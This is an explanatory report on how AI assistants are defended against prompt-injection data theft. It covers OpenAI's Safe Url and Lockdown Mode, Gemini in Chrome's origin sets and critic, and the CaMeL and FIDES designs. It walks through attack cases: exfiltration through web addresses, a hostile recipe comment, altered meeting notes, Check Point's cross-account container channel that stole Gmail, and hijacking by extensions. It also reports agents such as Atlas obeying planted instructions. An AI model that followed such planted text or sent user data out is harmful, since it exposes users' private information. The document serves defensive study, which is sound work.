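Safe Url instead tests whether the exact address was already public, independently of any user's conversation. An address that contains one user's secret probably wasn't. The check has four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
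2. When ChatGPT is about to fetch an address automatically, software looks for that address in the record.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT can fetch it without asking.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try something else or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

Suppose ChatGPT is comparing train fares. The rail company's fares page loads because its address is in the record. If the user's passport number is added to that address, the new address is not in the record, so the check blocks the automatic request even though the site is reputable. A check like this would probably have stopped EchoLeak's image from loading, since an address containing the stolen details would not have been in the record.

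The lookup is deterministic, so persuasive text can't change its result. But when it doesn't find an address, protection may depend on an approval prompt. OpenAI says the prompt shows the user the information ChatGPT would send, which is easier to judge than a long web address. OpenAI doesn't explain in either of its two posts what determines whether ChatGPT blocks a request or asks the user about it.

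The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, as well as searches and page visits in Deep Research. Similarly, the small programs that ChatGPT can build in its Canvas workspace run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and prompts the user for consent.

Safe Url causes false alarms because a page that went online an hour ago may not be in the record yet, and a private link to a parcel's tracking page may never be. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes one exception that should reduce them. As its author understands the system, ChatGPT treats an address that the user enters in a message as safe for the rest of that chat.

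The guarantee covers only data in the address. OpenAI says a page that passes the check may still be misleading or contain harmful instructions. Small leaks also remain possible because an agent's choice between public pages can reveal something to whoever runs them. One choice between two pages conveys one bit, which is enough to reveal whether someone has accepted a job offer. According to the blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges this leak in its technical paper on the method. The blog suggests making the agent reuse a stored copy of a page for a few minutes, or stopping it from opening the same address twice in one session. Either change would make the leak slower and harder to use but wouldn't end it.

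A check also protects only the features that use it. Embrace The Red reported the image route to OpenAI in early 2023 and found little interest in fixing it. Microsoft, which had the same problem in Bing Chat, applied a fix that May. OpenAI added a first version of the check in December 2023, but Embrace The Red later found ways around it, and found no check at all in the Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI strengthened the system around August 2025. Embrace The Red's author still worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and will build features without it.

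OpenAI fixed another gap in ChatGPT's safeguards on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way for data to leave that the safeguards did not treat as an outbound route. ChatGPT did not warn the user or ask for confirmation.

### Lockdown Mode: turning the routes off

OpenAI had announced Lockdown Mode a week before that fix. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode "deterministically disables" certain tools that an attacker could use to take data from conversations or connected apps. At first, it was available only on plans for larger organisations, schools and healthcare providers. In June 2026 OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

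The company's help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what changes:

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only cached (stored) copies of pages |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Canvas | Users cannot let its programs use the network |
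| Files | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, but users can still upload them |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access to outside services, and no changes made through apps, where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in workspaces that an organisation manages | Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow |

In ordinary browsing, opening a page sends a live request to the site, and whoever runs the site can read the requested address. With Lockdown Mode's cached browsing, ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI already holds, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. A deceived model may still request an address with a secret in it, but the attacker won't see the request. This should also close the small leak that Safe Url leaves, since the attacker can't see which pages the agent opens. Search results may be old or missing, so Lockdown Mode is a poor choice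 for checking whether a train is running late.

In source-sink terms, Lockdown Mode closes sinks but leaves sources open, so planted text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and distort its answer. Suppose a user uploads three builders' quotes, and one contains hidden text telling the assistant to recommend that builder. Limiting outgoing requests keeps the user's data private, but it can't stop the hidden text from influencing the recommendation.

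The mode also leaves some routes open. It doesn't change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, or stop users from sharing conversations. In managed workspaces, the apps that administrators allow add further risk, which OpenAI grades by source and sink. Reading through a trusted app is a medium risk because it can supply sensitive data but doesn't change anything that an outsider might see. Making changes through a trusted app is riskier, and OpenAI advises against it unless administrators are confident that only trusted people can see the result. An entry in a private calendar might meet that condition, but a comment on a document that outsiders can open would not, because the comment could contain the stolen data. OpenAI advises against any use of untrusted apps.

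An app cannot give ChatGPT access to files that the user has no right to open. If one role in a workspace grants a capability and a Lockdown Mode role restricts it, the restriction applies. On a personal account, however, the user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat from a menu. This makes the mode more convenient, but users may turn it off for live browsing in the same chat that contains their most sensitive file.

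### Why the mode is optional

OpenAI made Lockdown Mode optional because it removes useful functions. In February the company said the mode was for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people did not need it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said in June that the trade-off was worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk.

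Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quoted Stuckey's statement and welcomed the mode, mainly because it does not rely on AI systems that an attacker could also deceive. Willison also inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data.

That inference is reasonable. If training and Safe Url already stopped these attacks reliably, few people would have a reason to give up Deep Research and live browsing. Ordinary users may still rarely lose data, since most are less attractive targets than a company's finance director, and OpenAI may be right that they would lose more from the restrictions than from the attacks. But neither its announcement nor its help page gives figures for the remaining risk, so users have to decide whether to accept the restrictions without knowing how large that risk is.

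On the same day as Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for people who keep the riskier functions on. The label appears on a few functions in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex whose network access creates risks that the industry has not fully addressed. For example, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label in the settings, with an explanation of the risks and when access is appropriate.

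The label does not restrict anything by itself. The same settings screen has permissions that let the developer limit Codex to listed domains and to certain kinds of web request. OpenAI says it will remove a label once it decides that better safeguards have made the function safe enough for general use.

### A shared service between isolated containers

Check Point Research tested these boundaries and published the results on 8 September 2026 in Alexey Bukhteyev's report *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a kind of sandbox. Containers from different accounts could not communicate with each other directly, and none had direct access to the internet.

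Code often needs extra software packages, however, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the service also let a container attach notes to stored items, which a container belonging to another account could then read. Installing a package only requires downloading it, but the additional permission to write notes allowed data to pass between accounts.

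In Check Point's demonstration, a planted instruction first had to reach the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation. When the victim then sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it, but in the same turn also read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed the data to the attacker's session. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), an Austrian news report, adds that the victim's only clue was a label beside the answer, which the system logged after ChatGPT had read the mail.

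OpenAI's other controls did not cover this route. The data did not travel in a web address, so Safe Url had nothing to check. Even a perfect block on direct internet access would not have helped, because the attacker collected the data from inside OpenAI's own systems. Lockdown Mode might not have closed the channel either, since OpenAI does not list running code among the functions the mode disables. On a personal account, though, it would probably have cut off live access to Gmail, leaving the attacker less to steal.

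An isolated container is only as secure as the broadest permission that crosses its boundary. The rule that kept containers apart did not depend on the model's judgment, and no planted text could have weakened it. However, the exception for packages was too broad. If the containers had been able to download packages but not write notes, the model could not have used this service to pass on the mail, even if it had followed every planted instruction.

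According to eSecurity Planet, the channel had already closed by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the internal service. medianet reports that Check Point says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that later led to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Check Point traces both cases to the same internal service. If that is right, the excessive permission affected much more than one demonstration with a test mailbox.

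The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point also found a flaw in another feature of the app that let data out even when Lockdown Mode was on. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. OpenAI warns on its help page that the mode cannot guarantee that data won't be stolen, because risk may remain through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of functions and new techniques.

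In the container attack, the data at risk depended on which services the victim had connected to ChatGPT. eSecurity Planet therefore recommends disconnecting unneeded services, much as Varonis did for Copilot, and turning on "Always ask", which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also recommends limiting access and giving an agent a specific task rather than leaving it to decide how to handle an inbox. It suggests using logged-out mode for holiday research in Atlas, so that the agent browses without the user's accounts. A hostile hotel page could still mislead the agent about prices, but the agent would have no signed-in mailbox to search.

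## Gemini in Chrome: limiting which websites an agent can read and act on

OpenAI's controls limit how data leaves ChatGPT, while Google limits which websites Gemini in Chrome, the assistant in its web browser, can use during a task.

The limit matters most for auto browse, which scrolls, clicks and types for the user. It launched in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. Google's *The new era of browsing* says testers used it to file expense reports, collect tax documents and check whether they had paid their bills. The model runs in the cloud, but the actions happen on the user's device, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026). The agent therefore works in a browser that may already be signed in to the user's email, bank and shops.

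### The walls between websites

The same-origin policy is why people can visit an untrusted website while their bank is open in another tab. An origin is a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the standard that browsers follow, treats pages from the same origin as trusting each other and pages from different origins as potentially hostile. So a charity's page can't read a bank's page, even if it embeds the bank's page in a frame (an iframe).

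Site Isolation adds a second barrier by running different sites in separate processes, so that a hostile page that exploits a bug in the browser still can't easily read another site's data from memory. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, from the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, says all sites should be isolated from each other on desktop computers. On Android it promises this only for sites where the user has entered a password. The difference has become more relevant to agents since October 2026, when Google brought auto browse to subscribers in India on both desktop and Android, as reported by Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

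An agent can bypass the browser protections that keep sites' data separate without breaking them. Suppose a user has a bank account open in one tab and a public forum in another. The forum's code can't read the balance, but an agent with access to both tabs can read it and type it into a forum post. The browser treats both steps as ordinary user actions. Parker (2025) acknowledges in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a compromised agent free to use any site would be "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". In Hardy's terms, the agent is a confused deputy with ambient authority over every site where the user is signed in.

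### From a proposed action to a click

In Parker's design, published in December 2025, the main Gemini model is the planner, which reads web pages and proposes the next action. Google trains it on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting to make it give the user's instructions priority over anything on a page. Parker still calls the planner "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection, so the other parts of the design have to work even when the planner is wrong.

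If the planner wants to use a new website, a gating function decides whether that site is relevant to the task. Chrome keeps the approved origins in two Agent Origin Sets:

- Read-only origins can supply content to the model.
- Read-writable origins can also receive the agent's clicks and typing.

Chrome can withhold content from any other origin before it reaches the model. This applies even within a permitted page, so the agent should not see an unrelated advertisement in a frame. The planner can use pages that the user has explicitly shared, but it can't add an origin to the sets without the gating function's approval. The gating function doesn't receive untrusted web content, so a page's content can't directly influence whether its origin is added.

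A separate, deterministic check limits the URLs the model writes to known public ones, much as OpenAI's Safe Url does. If a page itself sends the browser to a new origin, a model checks that navigation too.

The User Alignment Critic, an action checker built with Gemini, then checks whether the proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try another plan or return control to the user after repeated failures. Parker says the design draws partly on CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, and on an earlier pattern that used two models.

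An injection classifier also checks every page the agent reads. It runs at the same time as the planner, and if it detects an attempt to manipulate the agent, Chrome should not act on that content. Parker says the classifier can't detect every attempt.

### What a hostile recipe page could reach

Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one website and fills a shopping cart on another. Suppose the user also has a bank and a webmail account open. The recipe site belongs in the read-only set and the grocer in the read-writable set. Someone has posted a comment under the recipe telling the agent to fetch the user's bank balance and send it to another website.

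If the classifier misses the comment and the planner follows it, the planner will propose opening the bank's site. The gating function should block this because a bank is unrelated to the lasagne task. If it allows the site by mistake, Chrome's list of sensitive sites should still trigger a request for the user's approval. The attacker also needs somewhere to receive the data. The other website isn't in the read-writable set, the address check should block an address with the balance added to it, and the agent can't type into the recipe site's comment box because that site is read-only.

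The agent can still read and act on the grocer's site, which may hold the user's home address, past orders and a saved payment card. A planted instruction could make the agent put the address in a public product review, where the attacker could read it. The origin sets wouldn't prevent this because the agent has permission to type on the grocer's site. The critic would have to reject the review as unrelated to buying ingredients, or Chrome would have to require the user's confirmation before posting it.

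Smaller manipulations are harder to catch. The comment might make the agent buy an expensive brand of olive oil, or six bottles instead of one. Buying olive oil fits the task, and the critic can't check the quantity against the recipe if it doesn't receive it. Keeping web content away from the critic protects it from planted text but removes evidence it needs to spot some mistakes. Parker accepts this tradeoff, saying the critic has less context but a simpler job.

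The critic is also exposed to attackers indirectly, through the planner. Parker says only that web content can't poison the critic "directly". The critic judges proposals written by the planner, and a deceived planner might describe a harmful action in a way that sounds useful.

Origin sets also do little when the attacker's text and the user's private data are on the same website. In webmail, for example, a stranger's message and the user's private messages normally share an origin. An agent asked to summarise today's mail has to read that origin, and the sets can't separate one message from another. The sets could stop the agent from taking the data to a different site, but if the task also involves replying to someone, the agent needs write access to the mailbox and could email the data out.

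### When Chrome asks the user

Some actions need the user's approval even on a permitted site. Parker describes three kinds of confirmation, and Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* also describes a review of the plan before work begins.

| When Chrome pauses | What the user does | What triggers the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task starts | Reviews the plan and clicks to start | Apparently deterministic: a standard step in the procedure |
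| Before opening certain banking, medical or other sensitive sites | Confirms the visit | Deterministic: a list of sites |
| Before signing in with a saved password | Gives permission | Apparently deterministic: the password manager controls access |
| Before a purchase, a message or another consequential action | Confirms, or completes the step personally | At least partly a model's judgment |

The last row covers much of the damage an agent could do on an ordinary website, and it has the weakest guarantee. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before these actions and that Google is still improving the accuracy of its classifiers. The help page says that Gemini "aims to ask" before it sends communications, changes the user's data or submits web forms, and warns that it might complete a purchase without permission. A list of sensitive sites doesn't have this problem, but it can't cover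 every site where an agent could harm the user, and it probably doesn't include the grocer's.

The password manager never gives the model the password, so a hostile page can't get the agent to reveal it. But once Chrome has signed in, the agent can use whatever the account offers. The user can also let Gemini sign in to a site automatically in future, and this permission lasts until the user removes it in the settings.

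The plan review is newer. It wasn't on Google's help page in April 2026, but by July the page included instructions for users to check that Gemini had understood their request and personal information. This could catch a misunderstanding before it does harm. It is less useful as a permission because, under the same instructions, Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them. A user can approve a plan to book a hotel without knowing which booking sites will receive their details.

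Google also tells users that monitoring the agent is the most important protection, and that they are responsible for its mistakes, including unexpected purchases. Chrome helps by showing a log of each step and letting the user stop the task or take over. But people use auto browse largely so that they can do something else while it works, and they save little time if they have to watch every click in a 20-minute booking.

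### A permission that a model grants

The gating function itself uses a model, at least for new sites, where Parker says a variant of the User Alignment Critic checks relevance. Agent Origin Sets therefore combine a model's judgment, which grants the permission, with ordinary software, which can then enforce it. If the bank is outside the sets, no text on the recipe page can change what the browser sends to the model. But the software will enforce the permission even if the gating function admitted the bank by mistake.

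Suppose a user is signed in to 30 websites and a task needs two. A perfect gate would block the other 28. If the gate wrongly admits an irrelevant site 2% of the time and errors are independent, a hijacked planner that requests all 28 has about a 43% chance of reaching at least one (1 − 0.98²⁸). The chance of serious harm is lower, because the admitted site might be a cinema account rather than the bank the attacker wanted. Stopping after a few refusals reduces the risk by limiting the planner's attempts. An attacker might also register a new domain whose name sounds relevant to the task, and a gate that doesn't read the page would have less evidence that the site is malicious.

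The errors of the gate and the critic probably aren't independent either, because both judge relevance and the gate uses a variant of the critic. A harmful step that seems relevant to the task could get past both.

Parker says Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable set, because it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how people used the agent. Without a separate read-only category, Chrome might have to make the recipe site in the lasagne example writable to let the agent use it. The agent could then type the user's details into a form on the hostile page.

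It isn't clear how far Google has moved beyond that version. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported in April that the team was tuning the defences on real-world use and had built more datasets of attacks. In later accounts, Google says that Chrome restricts the agent to relevant sites, but doesn't say whether the read-only set has shipped.

The default settings in Chromium's public code (2025), as of June 2026, turned on prompts for sensitive sites but turned off a separate confirmation for navigation to new origins. According to comments in the code, this confirmation, when on, normally checks with a server but can prompt the user instead. Another default let the agent's tool requests add new origins implicitly. Google can override such defaults in a released browser, and its servers may vet a site before the request arrives, so the code doesn't prove that Chrome's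 users lacked the check. But these possibilities make the protection harder for outsiders to verify, whereas Parker had presented origin sets as something people could audit "within the client", meaning in the browser itself.

Other parts of the code are more reassuring because their rules don't depend on Gemini's judgment of the page. When the agent navigates between origins, Chromium checks fixed lists first, with blocking taking priority over allowing, and runs a further check only if the lists don't settle the matter. The user must still confirm a visit to a site on the sensitive list, even if the agent already has general permission to visit its origin. Chromium's reasons for refusing to act on a page include a domain that imitates another, a warning from Google's Safe Browsing service and a numerical IP address in place of a domain name.

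### Outside tests

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports the most useful independent test. In late January and early February 2026, the researchers tested seven browser agents on small websites containing harmless statements about a person called Alice and the animals she liked. Some pages contained a frame from a different origin, and the researchers asked each agent to summarise the page or answer questions about it.

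Gemini read the frames from other origins, as did Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not. Gemini's result fits Google's statement that its first version had no separate read-only set, although a request to summarise a page might also make its frames relevant. The June 2026 Chromium code included an option to hide frames from other sites in screenshots, but the screenshot method it was part of was off by default.

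Gemini did better in other tests. It read other tabs only when the user included them, and it didn't read passwords shown as dots, or text hidden in the page's code. The researchers also tried a deliberately simple injection, asking each agent to follow the page's instructions. Gemini refused, citing its security rules. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode complied, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner then demonstrated data theft between origins in Atlas.

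They found that Gemini had the access needed for a theft if someone could get an injection past the model's defences, but they didn't demonstrate such an attack. They weren't trying to develop a sophisticated injection, so Gemini's refusal is weak evidence about how it would fare against a determined attacker. They also found it unclear how Google decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. They advised users to avoid agentic browsers for now.

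One of their concerns is that Gemini can carry false information from an earlier chat into a new one, even without an injection. If it once read a fake banking page, it might later give the user the criminals' telephone number as the bank's. Google's origin sets control which sites the agent can use during a session, so they may do nothing about a false statement already in its memory.

Other flaws involved browser extensions rather than web pages. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, found that a malicious extension with only basic permissions could take over the Gemini panel in Chrome. It could then use the camera and microphone, take screenshots of any website and read local files. Google fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, in early January 2026, before auto browse launched. In September 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI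 Browser Agents* that extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome and four other products. Origin sets limit which websites an agent can access, but an extension already runs inside the browser and may be able to interfere with the agent itself.

Google also runs its own attacks, using automated systems that create malicious test sites. Parker says the attacks' success rate guides changes to the defences but doesn't report the rate. Outside researchers can earn up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. According to The Hacker News (2025), qualifying attacks include those that cause actions without confirmation or steal sensitive data without "an effective opportunity for user approval". A theft that the user approved by mistake might not qualify, just as it might fall outside OpenAI's goal of preventing silent transfers.

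### Controls for organisations

Google has since made auto browse available to eligible business users in the United States, whose employers can add their own controls. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes data loss prevention rules in the paid Chrome Enterprise Premium service. These inspect an agent's data flows and can block transfers of sensitive company, personal or financial data to public AI models. Chrome's history also labels pages the agent opened in the background, which should help an investigator tell whether a person or the agent visited a site.

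Berschadski also says that an agent can't access or export data unless the employee has permission to do so. This is a sensible minimum, but the same restriction didn't prevent the Microsoft 365 Copilot leaks. Berschadski says the critic vetoes an attempted hijacking "instantly", but Google's help page says the safeguards as a whole don't guarantee protection against all risks.

Google's guide for administrators, *Gemini in Chrome*, lists policies that control auto browse and specify web addresses where it may or may not act. This option is simpler because a person sets the scope and no model has to judge relevance. One of Berschadski's examples is an agent that collects invoices from several billing sites. A finance department knows those sites in advance and could limit the agent to them. Someone looking for a cheap hotel in Lisbon usually doesn't know which sites the search will need,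 so a fixed list would be either too short to be useful or too long to give much protection.

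## CaMeL: permissions that follow each piece of data

Chrome's origin sets apply permissions by website, so they can't separate one message from another in a mailbox. CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind, labels each piece of data with its origin and the people who may read it. Ordinary software checks those labels before every tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in March 2025. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and the idea descends from the capabilities Hardy recommended for the compiler in his confused deputy example.

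### Two models, only one of which reads the mail

CaMeL builds on a proposal by Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It divides the assistant's work between two language models:

- The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. It never reads untrusted content.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted content, such as mail and web pages, and has no tools. The design assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment.

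Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes work between the privileged and quarantined models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the message, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the result as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, without having received any of the email's text.

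If the email contains planted instructions, the quarantined model may follow them, but the worst it can do is write a bad summary. The privileged model can safely receive an answer from a fixed list, such as whether a message is an invoice or a complaint, because software can check that the answer is on the list. It must refer to free text by a variable name, without seeing the text itself, because the text could contain the planted instructions.

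Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. A hijacked quarantined model could also write a message that persuades the user to copy private data to a hostile website, and no restriction on tools would prevent that.

### A corrupted address

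The two-model pattern has another weakness, which Debenedetti and colleagues illustrate with a user who wants to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. If someone has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return an outsider's address. The privileged model never sees the address, so it can't notice the error, and the assistant sends the document to the outsider even though the plan itself was sound.

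The pattern protects the control flow (which operations run, in what order and under what conditions) but not the data flow (the values that pass through those operations). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted this criticism and praised CaMeL as the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI.

### How CaMeL handles a request

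CaMeL keeps the two models but replaces the simple controller with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs line by line. A request goes through four steps:

1. The privileged model, or planner, writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. It does this before the agent opens any message or file.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It makes the tool calls itself and sends text to the quarantined model when the program needs a detail extracted. The program specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
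3. The interpreter attaches two labels to every value. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "readers" records who may see it. A value derived from others inherits their restrictions, so an address taken from a stranger's email is as untrusted as the email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that someone has written in advance for that tool. The policy examines the proposed call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or denies it.

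*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple policy for a banking assistant: it may change the account password only if the new password came from the user. In the paper's calendar example, labels allow only the user and the people invited to read an event, and they mark its description as trusted only if the user wrote it. CaMeL checks labels while the program runs because the description's author may be unknown until the software fetches the event.

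A CaMeL policy is a deterministic control, unlike Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which is a model.

The division of work may also improve privacy. Willison points out that the planner sees only the user's request, so the company running it doesn't need to receive the user's documents. A smaller model on the user's own device might be able to extract details from those documents, since extraction is easier than planning.

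### The same request with honest and altered notes

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the document to the person named in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the planner's program might be:

```
notes    = get_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_quarantined("title of the requested document", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("address of the person named", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
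send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

Suppose too that the policy for sending email allows the call only if the address came directly from the user or the person at that address is already a permitted reader of the document. The person in the notes is Bob, and the user shared the document with him last week.

| | Honest notes | Altered notes |
|---|---|---|
| Address that the quarantined model returns | Bob's | An outsider's |
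| Source label on the address | Meeting notes (untrusted) | Meeting notes (untrusted) |
| Permitted readers of the document | The user and Bob | The user and Bob |
| Result of the policy check | Send | Refuse, or ask the user |

The program is identical in both cases because the planner wrote it before anyone opened the notes. The altered notes cannot add a line that searches the mailbox for passwords. They can change only the title and the address, and the policy catches the changed address.

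The source label is also the same in both cases, so with only the first rule, CaMeL would have to block the honest request too. The second rule allows it because Bob already has access to the document. But people often ask for a document because they don't have it, and then the user would get an approval prompt for an ordinary email.

An attacker could also alter the title. If the notes name a different document that Bob may read, such as an old draft, the policy will allow the email and Bob will get the wrong file. No private data leaks, but the assistant has still failed to do what the user asked.

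### FIDES: a planner that may look

Microsoft published a similar design two months after CaMeL. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call it FIDES and describe how its labels combine. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then anything made from x and y has the readers

R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

so only people who may read both may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a budget, and Ben, Carla and the supplier may read the supplier's offer, then only Ben and Carla may read a comparison of the two. Trust works in a similar way, since a result is untrusted if anything that went into it was untrusted.

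Reader labels therefore avoid the main drawback of Reddy and Gujral's recommendation for Copilot, which was to keep outsiders' mail and internal documents apart. An assistant can make the comparison and show it to Ben, but can't send it to the supplier.

FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. Designers can require both or accept either one, depending on the tool.

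FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in how it plans. CaMeL's planner writes its program in advance and never sees what the tools return. FIDES plans one step at a time, and its planner sees any result that is as trusted as what it has already read. Software hides less trusted results in variables. If the planner opens one, its later decisions count as untrusted, and the policies may block them.

The planner can also learn a little about hidden data without opening it. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the latest emails proposes a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and software prevents it from answering anything else. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the date and guests directly into the calendar tool. A policy can treat the yes or no as safe to act on because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. The answer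 may still be wrong, and a hostile email could put a false meeting on the calendar.

### What the two designs guarantee

Both designs guarantee that no tool call that breaks a policy will run, provided that the labels and policies are correct and the user, planner and tools are trustworthy. CaMeL also prevents untrusted text from adding or reordering steps in the program. An attacker therefore gains nothing from more persuasive wording or repeated attempts.

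The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of what the assistant tells the user. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A summary that leaves out a supplier's price rise wouldn't violate any policy either, though it might harm the user more than a leaked message would.

The policies may be wrong. For example, a policy that trusts everything on a company's shared drive would let anyone with a stolen employee password supply the address in the meeting notes. Someone also has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues list as a limitation of CaMeL. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission settings confusing, is nervous about any system that makes ordinary users think about policies. Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues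 infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but the sender may have shared it more widely.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole task. One of their examples is a security assistant that must close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The assistant breaks this rule by finishing without making a required call, so no single call shows the violation.

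Information can also escape through side channels, meaning an agent's observable behaviour rather than the data it sends. Suppose an agent emails a supplier only if a private file shows money left in the budget. The email may contain nothing confidential, but the supplier can infer from its arrival that the budget isn't spent. Costa and colleagues exclude these leaks from FIDES's guarantee, along with clues from timing and the size of network messages. They say that preventing them completely would essentially mean barring the agent from any publicly visible action once it had used a tool that might read secret data. CaMeL's programs can also contain branches, so its designers face the same choice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of information flow in agents, treats these leaks as more serious, arguing that an attacker can make them efficient.

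Finally, the designs may require users to settle too many conflicts. When a policy denies a call, the agent can either abandon the step or request approval. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that frequent requests could cause approval fatigue.

### AgentDojo and its ageing attacks

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), whose first author was also Debenedetti. It contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in four simulated settings: a workspace with mail and a calendar, a travel service, a bank and the workplace chat service Slack. Researchers first count how many tasks the agent completes without an attack. They then plant instructions in the data that the tools return and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

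Costa and colleagues tested FIDES this way in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they removed cases that AgentDojo had scored wrongly, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. Hiding untrusted data therefore stopped most of the attacks, but the planner sometimes opened a variable that contained planted text, and then only the policy checks could stop the attack.

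These attacks are now too weak to separate good defences from bad ones. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested CaMeL and its own design, ELBA, on the Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4. Each model resisted all 105 attacks in every style of injection, even with the policies turned off.

Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated successful injections. They changed ELBA so that whenever one of its models read planted text, the model received that text as its task. Without policies, about 16% to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, all 735 attempts failed for every model. This test is better evidence for deterministic policies than the standard AgentDojo score, because it doesn't depend on how well current models resist older attacks. The test used ELBA rather than CaMeL, but Zhou and colleagues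 expect designs with two separate models to prevent such injections as well.

### How many tasks the agents still complete

The protection makes agents considerably less useful. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the number of completed AgentDojo tasks fell by up to 30% in the original work on CaMeL and FIDES. Tests in 2026 gave less favourable results than the CaMeL paper, which said its approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo.

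Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 tasks, without any attacks, and it completed 49. In another 22, the planner's program didn't do what the user had asked. They also tested an extension of CaMeL that checks the program before it runs. Both versions blocked another 17 tasks. The remaining 9 passed only in the extended version, mostly because CaMeL's own policies blocked them in the original. Since there were no attacks, all these blocks were false alarms.

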